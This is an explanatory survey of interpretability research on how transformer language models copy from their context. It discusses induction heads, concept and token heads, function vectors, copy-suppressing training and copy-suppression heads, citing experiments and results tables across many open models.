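A model whose token heads have been ablated often rewords a sentence it is asked to copy. The researchers tested Llama-2-7b on a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* in which the narrator, having reread his comments on a poet's lines, has caught himself borrowing "a kind of opalescent light" from the poet. They gave the model the sentence twice and let it begin a third copy. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. With 32 of its 1,024 heads ablated, it wrote "many times" instead of "in many cases" and "comments on" instead of "comments to", and reordered the phrases. It still copied "a kind of opalescent light" word for word, so the ablation did not remove all exact copying.

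Some outputs are poor paraphrases. Llama-2-7b left out "not without pleasure". OLMo-2-7b had the narrator reread the poet's lines instead of the comments, and Pythia-6.9b dropped the light and had him agree with his own comments. When the researchers ablated only 16 heads in Pythia and supplied more of the opening, the model reproduced nearly the whole sentence.

The researchers also tried a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b paraphrased the code correctly. With 32 token heads ablated, it replaced the loop with a *list comprehension*, a one-line expression that produces the same list. Llama-2-7b also wrote a list comprehension, but its version does something else.

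These are individual examples, with no count of how often a damaged model paraphrases or how much of the meaning it keeps. The researchers chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping copying altogether. Results also depend on how much the prompt supplies. When the damaged models had to write out a whole list of English words, instead of only its tenth item, Llama-3-8b copied the words without their numbers and Llama-2-7b used some of them in sentences. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words. A model without token heads may therefore fail to copy a list unaided, even if it scores well on English copying in the word-list test.

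### Meaning that works in any language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should work in a language that the original text did not contain. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* tests this by patching the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another. In the first prompt, Llama-2-7b translates the Spanish "niño" ("child") into Italian. In the second, it translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. With the outputs from the Spanish prompt patched into the Japanese one, the model writes "孩子", the Chinese for "child".

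The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, when the model produced the patched concept almost 40% of the time. Feucht notes that this is close to the model's accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese without patching. Patching heads that carry function vectors, which represent the task the model is doing, can instead change the language while keeping the concept. That worked from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, but not from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese.

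The patching shows that what concept heads carry can be expressed in several languages. The researchers think the representation probably still leans towards English because the models were trained mostly on English text, and the patching does not rule this out.

A follow-up examined what these heads extract from a word. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the output-value matrices of the 80 top concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

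L = Σ_h W_O(h) W_V(h)

Multiplying a word's vector by L gives roughly what the concept heads would write if they all attended to that word. The researchers tried analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest remaining vector should be Beijing. The nearest vector was correct 80% of the time after multiplication by L and 47% of the time with the raw vectors. A matrix built from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with both matrices, perhaps because a plural changes the meaning and adds an "s".

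In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) extended the question from words to sentences. They gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence, and spoiled the examples by using either correct translations in a mixture of languages or unrelated sentences in the right language. They then used patching to find the heads that best restored the correct next token in each case. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of shared heads divided by the number in at least one set). This means the sets shared about 23% of their heads, compared with 5% expected by chance, so they are mostly separate but not independent.

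When Lasnier and colleagues removed the meaning-related heads and asked for translations out of English, the model often repeated the English sentence. This is nearly the reverse of the *Pale Fire* result, where the model paraphrased after the token heads were removed, though the heads behind that paraphrasing may not be the ones removed here. Lasnier and colleagues could also induce translation by adding the meaning-related heads' average output over many sentences. An average can't contain the meaning of the particular sentence to translate, so it must carry something more like an instruction to produce an equivalent.

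A similar split appears when the meaning comes from a picture, where there are no words to copy. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model that takes images and text as input names a shape in a given language. Patching 32 heads from a run with another image made the model name that image's shape, still in the original language, in 82% of cases. Patching 16 different heads changed the language in 95% of cases and never changed the shape.

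### The two routes and pronouns

On the word lists, either both routes led to the same answer or only one of them could do the task. With pronouns, they can lead to different answers. Suppose that a text calls a technician "he", then mentions a customer who is "she", and then needs a pronoun for the technician. Repeating the latest pronoun gives "she", while retrieving the technician together with his pronoun gives "he". People hardly ever get this wrong. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 83% of the time when the customer was left out and 51% when she was included.

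In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) treat repeating the latest pronoun as the token route and retrieving the pair as the concept route. They used patching to find attention heads for each route, then ablated the heads in rank order on 50 new examples per route. The table gives the accuracy before and after ablation.

| Model | Concept heads ablated | Accuracy | Token heads ablated | Accuracy |
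|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

In most of the models, the concept route depends on a few heads. Ablating the same number of random heads caused a drop of at most 0.07, so the large drops are specific to the heads that patching identified. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, whose drop of 0.04 was no larger than the drop from ablating random heads. The token route is spread over many heads with small effects. Even the drop in OLMo-2-1B is weaker evidence than it seems, because ablating 72 random heads caused a drop of 0.22.

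Silencing a single token head raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, though the paper reports a gain of 0.40 but lists accuracies that differ by 0.28. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the token and concept routes compete, and that silencing the token route lets the concept route supply the right pronoun.

That is plausible, but the test does not clearly show it. In the sample prompt for the token-head ablation, the technician comes after the customer, so the latest pronoun is also the correct one, and removing a head that repeats the latest pronoun should not help. It is also uncertain whether these concept heads are the ones that copy "windowpane", because Trinley and colleagues selected them with a different test that used single-token pronouns.

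An analysis by Trinley and colleagues complicates the idea that the concept route copies from the context. They modelled each prediction as a mixture of three influences: the pronoun used for the technician in the text, the latest pronoun, and the pronoun the model associates with technicians. The mixture closely matched the predictions of ten models, with similarities between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving the technician's stated pronoun out of the mixture made little difference and sometimes improved the match. Inside the models, the stated pronoun and the stereotype occupied overlapping parts of the residual stream, and the researchers argue that both use the concept route. If so, that route can produce a "he" learned in training even when the context uses "they".

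### Word meaning is not style

None of these experiments measured style. The concept score tests single words and names. The library notice shares the ferry notice's style, but a model could not produce it by copying the meanings of the ferry notice's words. Removing token heads can also change the style, as when Llama-2-7b left out "not without pleasure", a phrase that contributes to the narrator's roundabout manner as much as to his meaning.

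The ablations therefore show that a model can lose exact wording and keep much of the meaning, but they do not identify a circuit for style. Finding heads whose activations differ between styles would not identify one either. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) selects heads by giving a model pairs of answers with the same meaning in different styles. It trains a simple classifier on each head's activations at the last token and keeps the heads whose classifiers distinguish the styles most accurately. High accuracy means that a head's output contains information about the style of an answer the model has just read. The head might play no part in producing that style when the model writes, or in taking a style from examples. To test whether it does, researchers would have to patch or ablate the head during writing and check whether the style changes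 while the meaning stays the same.

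## Can a model learn from its context without copying it?

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model writes "Cairo". That word isn't in the prompt, so the model cannot have copied it. Researchers call a task like this *abstractive*. In an *extractive* task, the prompt contains the answer. For example, in "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the task is to pick the first of the three words, so the answer is "pen".

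*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* hypothesizes that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, which would include both kinds of task. It proposes that these heads can match tokens that are similar as well as tokens that are identical. If A\* was followed by B\* earlier, and the current token A resembles A\*, the model predicts a B that resembles B\*. On this view, "Egypt:" is an approximate match for the earlier "Greece:", and "Cairo" is an approximate copy of "Athens".

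"In-context learning" has two meanings, which makes the hypothesis harder to test. One is few-shot learning, which means doing a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. The other is the fall in loss from early to late tokens, which is what the 2022 paper measured. The paper used this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of task, and predicted that it would correlate with few-shot learning on average. In later experiments, the two often did not correlate.

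### Heads that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. For each task, such as giving the opposite of a word, they did the following:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make new prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything.
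3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

The score for a head h is the average over tasks and prompts of:

effect(h) = P(correct | shuffled prompt, h replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the largest effects and added up their average outputs for a task, calling the sum a *function vector*. When they added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, GPT-J often did the task on a single word with no examples. Accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions the model gets right when given ten examples.

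Copying can't explain this. The vector is an average over prompts with different words in them, so it doesn't contain the answer to any particular question, and the new prompt has no examples to copy from. The vectors often favour the kind of word the task calls for, but Todd and colleagues found that this information was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

### Removing one kind of head at a time

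A function vector can trigger a task, but models may not rely on one when they have real examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating them in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others.

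The scores are still correlated, since a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than about nine in ten of the model's heads. Ablating many induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

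The order reversed on the loss measure. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens more, though the difference shrank in larger models. The findings of the 2022 paper and of Yin and Steinhardt can therefore both be right for what each measured.

The few-shot comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens. They sensibly used different tasks for selection and testing, but heads that help with some few-shot tasks are still more likely to help with others.

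The balance also depends on how developers build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Removing many induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more in these models than in an ordinary one. The paper also measured the damage at each position in a 4,096-token context. Removing function-vector heads did more harm early in the text, but that harm levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. This makes sense if a model needs only a little text to identify a task but has more to copy as the context grows.

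Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them while it was learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which then declined, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They conjecture that models learn to copy first and then build the more complex function-vector mechanism on that ability, and they suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

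### Training that doesn't reward copying

Sahin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Yin and Steinhardt suggest, but they changed the reward for copying instead of removing heads. They first published it as *In-Context Learning Without Copying* and then, at the EMNLP 2026 conference, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained two models with a billion weights each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The ordinary model's loss included every token. The HAPAX model's loss left out position j whenever

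(x_(i−1), x_i) = (x_(j−1), x_j) for some earlier position i

where x_j is the token at position j. These are the 31.7% of tokens that complete a pair already seen in the context. The model still reads them, but how well it predicts them has no effect on its weights.

Suppose the ferry notice appears twice in a row. In the second copy, "ferry" follows "The" again, so it doesn't count, and neither does anything after it. The second copy's opening "The" does count, because the previous full stop was followed by "Passengers".

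At that "The", an induction head would promote "Passengers", which would add to the loss. Throughout the training text, a token counts toward the loss only if it has never followed the current token before, so repeating what came next last time is always wrong where the loss counts. The rule therefore still penalizes copying at the wrong moment without rewarding the model for correctly copying a pair.

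The trained model shows signs of this. Its accuracy at repeating natural passages fell as training went on. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Only one of the trained model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while twelve did in the ordinary model.

Leaving out a third of the tokens could also have harmed HAPAX by giving it less to learn from. To check, Sahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out at random. It repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so HAPAX's low accuracy was due to which tokens were left out.

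The drop at the end of training (step 19,900) was 66%, smaller than the drop at step 5,000, so the model recovered some ability to copy. The experiment therefore tests a model whose copying is weak and develops late, rather than one that can't copy.

### What the HAPAX model could still do

As expected, HAPAX did worse than the ordinary model on most extractive tasks. The two models differed significantly on 24 of the 28 tasks, and HAPAX was worse on 23 of those 24. It chose the first of three words correctly 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

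On 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt, the models were about equal. HAPAX was better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a significant difference. But some of these tasks have very few possible answers, so the examples often contain the right one, and a model can score well by copying it. Sahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. HAPAX was then better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference. The table gives accuracy in per cent on some of the tasks.

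| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Capital of a country | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

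The count of 26 out of 28 makes HAPAX look better than it is. The sentiment task has two labels, "positive" and "negative". If the right answer is "positive", excluding it leaves five examples all labelled "negative", and a model that follows the examples will get the question wrong. HAPAX training discourages a model from repeating a label after the same punctuation, which helps in this test whether or not the model has understood the task.

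The same tendency hurts HAPAX in the standard test. It scores 17.4% on sentiment, far below the 50% that guessing between two labels would give, so it must often have written something other than a label. This is a real loss, since people who use few-shot prompts for classification want the model to reuse the labels they supply.

Tasks with many possible answers give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changes the scores. HAPAX scored higher in all eight significant comparisons on word forms, synonyms, antonyms and translation, in both versions of the test. This shows that a model can do these tasks at least as well after training that suppresses copying. It doesn't show that HAPAX is better at working out the task, because some of its advantage may come from not copying a wrong word from the prompt.

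The results are also evidence against the idea that copying has to come first. With answers excluded, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for abstractive tasks.

The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, however, improved abruptly in the ordinary model but got worse in HAPAX. When Sahin and colleagues restricted the measure to texts in which copying could predict neither token, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. So, at least in these models, the sudden improvement that the 2022 paper took as a sign of in-context learning in general was mostly an improvement in copying.

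*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing induction heads during training made in-context learning worse, and strengthening them made it better. Although this looks like the opposite result, the HAPAX results would lead us to expect it, because the paper measured in-context learning by how much the loss fell later in the text. The finding doesn't show that models need induction heads to learn an abstractive task from examples.

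### The stricter variant and the size of the models

A stricter version of HAPAX also leaves out near-repeats, bringing the total left out to 52.5% of tokens. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 89% below the ordinary model's. On abstractive tasks, it beat the ordinary model in 7 of 24 significant comparisons, or 16 of 26 with answers excluded. Its average accuracy on these tasks was 10.9%. But it translated better than either of the other models.

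The researchers plausibly attribute the poor results to the loss of useful training signal, but the results would also fit a version of the older hypothesis in which approximate copying matters. The control with randomly excluded tokens can't separate these explanations because it left out only 31.7% of tokens. A control that left out 52.5% at random would show how much of the damage comes from having fewer tokens to learn from.

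Models with a billion weights are tiny by current standards, and many of the scores are very low. HAPAX did significantly better on antonyms, but it scored 2.2% against 0.7%, which is too low to show much about either model's ability. More examples did help on most tasks, so the models were using their context and not just recalling facts.

Sahin and colleagues also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights. HAPAX was better on 19 of the 27 abstractive tasks with a significant difference, and on all 29 with answers excluded. It was still weak on sentiment in the standard test, scoring 28.8% against the other model's 61.9%. Two more pairs of billion-weight models, with different random starting points, showed similar patterns.

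Experiments on small models can refute the claim that few-shot learning always requires a sudden rise in copying, since a single counterexample is enough, but they can't show how a large model with ordinary training does the same tasks. Tests with single-word answers also reveal little about longer tasks, such as following a worked solution through several steps, where a model may need to copy names and numbers.

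### Adding copying practice

If the strength of a model's induction heads limited its few-shot learning, more practice at copying should improve that learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They inserted snippets into the training data, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At first a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and the share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. They trained models of the same size with the same amount of computation, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

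Training on the snippets had little effect on standard benchmark scores. On a second set of tests, mostly simple word tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, models trained with and without snippets performed similarly at the two smaller sizes. At a billion weights, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better.

Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the word tasks.

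| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Snippets, induction heads removed | Snippets, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text depended most on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that a head can show the signature of induction without contributing much to the model's performance, and suggest that the snippets created heads that can substitute for one another. The figures for the smallest model are noisy, since removing random heads from it raised the score by 17%.

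The billion-weight models are also a weaker example of this than the paper's summary implies. At that size, the model trained on natural text performed better, but it also had more induction activity. It had 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the model trained with snippets, and its early peaks were higher. The smaller models support the conclusion more directly, because snippets gave them slightly more induction heads but didn't consistently improve their performance.

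The drops in the table don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because some of the word tasks are extractive, such as choosing a word from a list, and Sabry and Belz did not spare heads that also carry function vectors.

### How far the two come apart

The HAPAX results are good evidence that a model can learn to infer simple tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying, but they don't show that the two abilities are separate in an ordinary model. When Sahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from their ordinary model, few-shot accuracy fell almost to zero. Those heads supply the labels that induction heads match, and evidently something that few-shot learning uses too. The HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually as they removed its previous-token heads, so its training seems to have spread few-shot learning across more components.

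Tasks also differ in how much copying their answers require. Picking a word from a list requires copying the exact token from the prompt, while producing a past tense usually doesn't. In classification, the model has to judge the new text and then copy a label from the examples.

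## What makes a model start repeating earlier text, and what holds it back?

A model reading a long document finds matches with earlier text at almost every step, yet most of what it writes is new. To copy, it has to settle whether the next token should come from the context and, if so, from which position. An ordinary transformer has no separate component for either decision, so both depend on how the contributions of many attention heads add up.

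Choosing which position to read from seems to be more specialised than copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment that removed heads in order, starting with those that copied least. The model's total copying ability fell almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute something to it. Prefix matching, which determines where a head reads, identifies induction heads more clearly than copying does.

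### Opening words

The simplest way to make a model continue a passage is to supply its opening words. Suppose a ferry company's conditions of carriage are 1,000 tokens long and contain "the" forty times, each time before a different word. One sentence reads "Passengers must show the purser their tickets."

If the only word to match in the new text is "the", an induction head finds forty matches. With the numbers from the earlier worked example (a score of 6 for a match, 0 elsewhere, and 8 added to the logit at full attention), each match gets about 2.4% of the attention. This raises the probability of a word that started at 1% to only 1.1%, so the next word depends on the model's ordinary prediction.

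Now suppose the new text ends in "Passengers must show the". One earlier place matches this in full, and the other 39 match only "the". If each further matching token adds 2 to the score, the full match scores 12 and gets 91% of the attention. The probability of "purser" rises from 1% to about 93%, because the extra matching words both single out a position to copy from and make copying strong enough to beat the alternatives.

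Some heads would use only part of the four-word opening. In the head that Oskin found most sensitive to longer matches, a third matching token added nothing. For a head like that, "show the" works as well as the whole opening as long as it occurs only once, so having distinctive words matters more than having many.

Once the model writes "purser", the match with the earlier text is a token longer, so the model tends to keep copying. Many earlier repetitions of the same passage strengthen this effect and can produce a loop.

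### Asking for it

A request can lead a model to repeat a passage without quoting the words that precede it. Godey and Artzi hid the sentence "The special magic number is:", followed by seven random digits, in filler text and ended the prompt with "What is the special magic number?" When the text was no longer than those used in training, ordinary models with full attention found the number nearly every time. The task is easier if the model starts its answer with "The special magic number is", because this supplies the opening words that an induction head needs.

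That doesn't help when the answer must be a bare name. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, from September 2026, tested such requests on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. One prompt gives the name printed on a badge, then asks the model to respond with only that name.

The main experiment let the position that produces the answer read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The surrounding words could not read the name at any layer, so they could not pass it on. The model never produced the right person when the window was in the first half of its layers, but it did with windows in the second half, and the best success rate approached 100% as the researchers widened them. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end. When the researchers instead blocked attention to the name in one window at a time, the most failures came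 from blocking these same groups.

So late layers can retrieve a name without help from the words around it, but this is copying only in a loose sense, because the experiment counted "George" as a success for "Orwell". It also left out cases in which cutting off the surroundings had already made the model give a wrong name or an ungrammatical answer. In the earlier test, which cut off only the surroundings, almost half of the outputs referred to the right person in different words. Two of the five prompts produced many outright failures. For example, the model answered "Mouse" when asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" is a person's name.

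The words around the name seem to help the model find it rather than store it themselves. In the two worst prompts, cutting off the surrounding words sharply reduced the late layers' attention to the name. Restoring that attention to its usual strength made almost all answers refer to the right person again. But when the answering position could not attend to the name itself, the surrounding words hardly ever supplied it. A closely related description helped somewhat. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" increased the number of correct answers, though most were still wrong, while adding "a human" made little difference.

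### A model with a copying gate

Godey and Artzi's Copy-Paste Language Model, published in October 2026, makes the two decisions visible by adding a small copying component beside the step that turns vectors into logits.

The *gate* decides whether to copy. The vocabulary gets one extra entry, a copy marker that the model never writes, and the gate c is the probability of this marker. The *pointer* decides where to copy from. It matches queries with keys as an attention head does, and gives each position j in the context a probability a(j). The *sink* is an additional key that belongs to no position. The share of the pointer's probability that falls on it, s, hands the choice back to the ordinary vocabulary. The full calculation is:

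p_copy(v) = Σ a(j), over the positions j that hold token v

λ = c × (1 − s)

p(v) = (1 − λ) × p_vocab(v) + λ × p_copy(v)

The probabilities a(j) leave out the sink and sum to one. Suppose the gate is 0.6 and the sink gets 0.25, so λ is 0.45. If the ordinary vocabulary gives "purser" 5% and the pointer gives it 90%, the final probability is 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.90, or about 43%. Training uses the usual loss on this final probability, and nobody labels which tokens the model should copy.

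Godey and Artzi trained pairs of models with 1.7 billion weights, one with the copying component and one without, on contexts of 4,096 tokens. Some models could attend to the whole context, some only to the last 256 tokens, and hybrids had layers of both kinds. The table shows how much sooner the copy-paste models reached the ordinary models' final loss, and how often each model found the magic number, averaged over contexts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

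| Attention | Training speed-up | Number found, ordinary | Number found, copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.25× | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Hybrid | 1.25× | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Last 256 tokens | 2× | 14.3% | 99.4% |

The component also cut the record time by 11.3% in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

On random sequences shown twice, copy-paste models with full or hybrid attention predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested. Ordinary models got worse as the distance between the two copies grew. With 2,048 tokens in total, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 from guessing evenly among all tokens. With 128 tokens in total, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads (those with an induction score above 0.3), while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The pointer apparently does work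 that these heads would otherwise do.

The faster training is weaker evidence about copying than it seems, because predictions improved even for tokens where the gate was close to zero. When Godey and Artzi stopped the pointer's errors from adjusting the rest of the network in a smaller model, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes and have a tiny vocabulary gained nothing from the pointer. These results support their explanation that the pointer helps mainly by giving the network a better training signal, since most of that signal is normally lost on the way back through the step from vectors to a large vocabulary.

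A model may be copying even when its gate is nearly shut, because the remaining induction heads can still raise a token's probability through the ordinary vocabulary. The sink improved predictions when attention was limited to a 32-token window but made no difference with windows of 512 tokens or more.

### When copying gives the wrong answer

To see whether an ordinary model is copying, researchers need prompts on which copying and following a rule lead to different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used made-up words. In one prompt, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt then gives three combinations:

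- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
- big one zud = zud-or-um

The model has to complete "big many wug". Following the rule gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule.

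Blocking attention to one part of the prompt showed which part controlled the answer. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the *-um* in the closest example had about twice the effect of blocking "many" in the question. In the models that followed the rule, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking *-um*. OLMo-2-7B switched from relying mainly on the example to relying mainly on the question between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. It did not pick the right answer from four candidates more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the answer unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

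Weakening the copying did not make a model produce the right answer. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer. The penalty cut those heads' attention to the misleading ending almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Another model learned to write it after training on synthetic documents that contained definitions of endings followed by prompts to produce them.

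Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, had more success with removal. They gave models prompts such as "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", where the numbers count vowels and the answer is 3. A model makes a copying error if it writes 2 or 5. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to these errors, then set the weights of the neurons that contributed most in a single block of layers to zero. This improved accuracy on most of the other few-shot tasks they tried, and the few drops were small.

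The two findings are compatible if the pruned models already gave the right answer a fair probability, but gave the copied answer a higher one. In Yang and colleagues' task, the small model didn't give the right answer enough probability for it to replace the copied one. The vowel test is also a loose measure of copying, because a random wrong guess among counts of 1 to 8 would match one of the two examples 2 times in 7. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may have other causes.

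### Heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads work against copying when a model processes ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of one, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. The paper's example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war".

1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the context, in this case "love".
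2. The suppressing head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a summary of their work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without this head, GPT-2 Small predicts "love and love".

The suppressing head resembles an induction head with two changes. It attends to the token that the model is about to write instead of the current one, and it suppresses that token instead of promoting the one after it. McDougall and colleagues found that the head's weights fit this description. When they gave it the vector for a predicted token, the strongest match was that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When they made it attend to a single token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most for 84.7% of the vocabulary.

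McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only for the context tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. This version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output probabilities over a large sample of web text. The result is unusually strong evidence about a single head because it covers ordinary text instead of a specially designed task, but it doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given passage. They found weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models.

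The same head also scored highest at anti-induction, which means matching a repeated prefix and making the token that followed it less likely. Similar heads in larger models may therefore suppress copying in general. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines whether such heads specifically suppress false statements in a prompt, and its results suggest that they have limited ability to single out falsehoods. A head that suppresses copying regardless of truth would also make a model less likely to repeat a correct statement.

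Copy suppression complicates experiments that remove copying heads. If the copying heads no longer promote a name, the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress, which offsets part of the drop in performance. In one test with names, this accounted for 39% of the model's recovery after McDougall and colleagues removed its main copying heads. A small drop can therefore understate how much the removed heads normally contribute.

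It is uncertain why training produces these heads. They may correct crude copying by earlier layers, or they may restrain the model's overconfidence. The GPT-2 head reduces that overconfidence, while most other heads increase it, but this is consistent with either explanation.

### Copying develops first

If suppression corrects copying, a model should pass through a stage in which it copies too much. Dahiya and Blondin found such a stage in *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026). They gave Pythia models unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence stops just before naming the person John hands a drink to. The next word should be Mary, but a model that repeats the most frequent name will write John.

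Early in training, the models did worse than chance. The version with 160 million weights scored Mary above John in 31.7% of sentences after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Throughout this period, it was getting better at predicting text in general. Nine other training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights showed the same dip.

At the low point, a set of heads was already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed which name those heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from other sentences shifted the scores towards Mary. The head that later lowered the repeated name's score the most gave that name less than 1% of its attention at the low point and 85% a thousand steps later.

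The strongest test put this head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. Across models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, this closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final scores and raised accuracy to between 69% and 89%. The missing head was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

The suppression heads in Pythia make the wrong name less likely. On the same kind of sentence, the suppression head in GPT-2 Small makes the correct name less likely, because other heads are copying that name, but the effect is too small to change the answer. Dahiya and Blondin also leave open why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training text. An experiment that delayed copying during training could help distinguish between these explanations.

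### Copying in reasoning traces

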